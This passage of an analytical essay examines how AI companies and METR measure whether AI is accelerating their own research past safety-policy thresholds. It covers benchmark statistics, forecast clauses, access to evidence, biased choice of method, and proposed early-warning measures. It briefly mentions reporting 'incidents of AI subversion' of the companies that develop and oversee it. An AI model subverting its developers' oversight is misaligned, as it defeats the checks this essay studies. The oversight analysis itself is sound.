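The example is optimistic because the company knows its old pace exactly and knows when the change happened. It also only has to detect that the pace has risen, whereas a company with a 2x threshold has to tell a doubling from a smaller speedup, such as 1.5x, which would be 22.5 points a year. The gap between those two paces is 7.5 points a year, half the gap in the example, and with a scatter of 2 the company needs ten months to reach 2.6 standard errors. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers about a year of faster progress, and its 95% interval still includes both 1.5x and 2x.

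### Clauses about duration and forecasts

Delay affects the three companies' thresholds differently. OpenAI counts a speedup only after it has lasted several months, and Google DeepMind counts one only if AI has already been used to achieve it. Anthropic counts a doubling that it "observes or expects".

A duration clause adds little delay at 2x, because the company needs about six months of models to see the doubling anyway. At OpenAI's fivefold threshold, the clause causes most of the delay. If the company in the example went from 15 to 75 points a year, the gap would be 3.5 standard errors after two models, two months apart. OpenAI would still have to wait for the rest of the "several months" while progress continued at five times the old pace. The wait helps it avoid mistaking one exceptional model for a trend, since two models are very few for judging whether a pace will last.

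Anthropic's clause could remove the delay, because it lets the company act on a forecast. According to Zinner's account of the company's prospectus, Anthropic did this on 10 November 2026, when it reported that it had determined the threshold was met based on expected progress. A company has good data for such a forecast, including the scores of its unfinished models.

But forecasters can also expect too little. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. If Anthropic had relied on forecasts like these, the word "expect" would not have led it to decide any earlier. A forecast clause is useful only if the company also acts on observations that contradict the forecast.

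Anthropic's policy requires a forecast even after a doubling has been observed, because the trend must also seem likely to bring greater acceleration. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The forecast is therefore uncertain even for investigators with extensive access.

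Outsiders could judge a company's forecasts if it published them with dates. For example, it might write in March that it expected its best model to score between 165 and 170 by September, and readers could compare that range with the actual score. A company that regularly forecast too low would have to explain why anyone should trust its judgement that it had not crossed a threshold.

### Who holds the evidence

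Anyone can check the scores and release dates of public models. Companies hold almost everything else, including the scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for each training run, staff surveys and records of which ideas came from AI. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on such material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence as internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff.

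METR's later investigation shows how much an outside body needs to see. Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also shared measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the benchmark scores of internal models.

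Investigating a speedup also takes time. METR began its investigation on 12 August and published on 5 November. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that period as it used to make in more than five months. An evaluator who worked inside the company permanently could avoid much of this delay. Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators, and in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, its co-founder Sam McCandlish cited METR's work as an example of why they are a good idea.

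Giving one evaluator access still leaves the public dependent on that evaluator. METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but METR says they have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR's staff also disagreed about how to interpret what they saw. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions about it.

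### Choosing the method after seeing the scores

A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can change the reported speedup without altering any data. In Epoch AI's figures, the best public score rose from 150.3 in early October 2025 to 161.7 in late April 2026, or about 21 points a year. From then until mid-August it rose by less than one point, or about 2.5 points a year. The fitted trend over the whole period since September 2024 is 14 points a year. Against that trend, an analyst could report a speedup of 1.5x or a near halt, depending on the dates chosen.

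This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly, because researchers naturally look for faults in surprising results but often don't in expected ones. If they review the benchmarks after measuring a ratio of 2.3 but not after measuring 1.7, the published figures will tend to be too low.

A company could prevent much of this by publishing its method before the next model is finished. The method would need to specify:

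- the benchmarks in the index, and how the company adds new ones
- the baseline period, by date or by model
- how to choose the breakpoint
- whether unreleased models count, and from what date
- what the company does when its estimate is uncertain

The last item, the standard of proof, can decide the outcome by itself. METR estimates a speedup of 1.9x for Anthropic, with an interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. If the threshold is crossed when the central estimate reaches 2x, Anthropic falls just short. If crossing requires confidence that the pace has doubled, Anthropic falls well short, because the interval goes down to 1.5x. But if staying below the threshold requires confidence that the pace has not doubled, Anthropic has crossed it, because the interval goes up to 2.8x.

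For some months, nobody will be able to tell whether the pace has doubled. A rule can let the company continue as normal until a doubling is proven, or it can require precautions until a doubling is ruled out, some of which will prove unnecessary. Requiring proof suits a threshold that halts development, where false alarms are very disruptive, while requiring the company to rule a doubling out suits one that triggers only reports and extra logging.

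One objection is that a method fixed in advance goes out of date. Benchmarks become too easy, and a new training technique may improve skills that the index does not cover. When a company changes the index, it could report a few models' scores on both the old and new versions, so that readers can see how much of a change in pace comes from the new tests.

Keeping the benchmarks fixed also makes them easier to train for, which could exaggerate progress. The company has little reason to train for them deliberately, since higher scores bring it closer to its own threshold, but it has a commercial reason to score well. To limit this, an outside evaluator could hold some of the tests and keep them secret.

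Secrecy is harder to justify here than for research results. McCandlish worries that explaining what drives the speedup would help competitors go faster, but a rule for choosing a breakpoint or a list of baseline models reveals nothing about what drives it.

### Proposals for earlier warning

Lowering the alert level on the same index to 1.5x would help less than it might seem, because the change would be half as large as a doubling and therefore harder to see. With a scatter of 2, a pace that jumped to 1.5x and stayed there would be only 1.4 standard errors above normal after six months. The company could raise the alarm on weaker evidence, such as a gap of one standard error, but then a company at its normal pace would have about a one-in-six chance of setting it off at any given check. That may be acceptable if the alert only starts an investigation.

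Other proposals rely on signs that appear before the scores change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a lack of real-time indicators that would warn of rapid gains. It proposes that leading companies build shareable models of their own automation, using data such as the number and length of experiments AI agents run, the share of code they write, their error rates and the kinds of research problems people delegate to them.

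The most detailed list of measures comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They argue that no single measure is reliable and that combinations are more informative. For example, AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions and staff finding more defects in AI-written work are more worrying together than either is alone. They also recommend measuring how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research, since a company would be in a better position if its safety work also doubled in speed.

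Because some of the data are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues divide up the reporting:

| Who | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Companies | track staff numbers, how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided, and what AI systems have permission to do |
| Governments | collect confidential reports on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, on incidents of AI subversion, and on spending, possibly published only as industry totals |
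| Third parties | estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources, and design surveys and time-tracking tools |

Industry totals would protect companies' secrets, but they would hide a doubling at one company. If one of five equally large companies doubled its pace and the others did not change, the average pace would rise by only 20%. Governments would need each company's figures to notice the doubling, even if they published only the total.

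*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that nobody has determined what value of these measures would indicate too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity and their use of coding agents, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. Measures of defects also lag, because staff can't count a defect until they discover it. The paper adds that none of the companies' figures measures how well staff understand the work AI does for them.

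The proposal to halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months sets a level, though METR cannot yet measure horizons that long. Anthropic's policy allows for earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding requirements, but does not specify any. Productivity survey results and the share of research that AI leads are the obvious candidates. Both can rise much faster than the pace of progress, so a company could reasonably attach only mild requirements to them, such as a faster review of its benchmark scores or an invitation to an outside evaluator.

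*Comprehension Audits* also cites a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. This rule does not depend on detecting a speedup. A three-month delay would give the company that long to test each model before it could influence its successors. It would also slow the feedback loop, since each generation would start helping later. However, safety researchers would lose early access to the best tools unless the rule exempted them, and a company that adopted the delay alone would fall behind its competitors.
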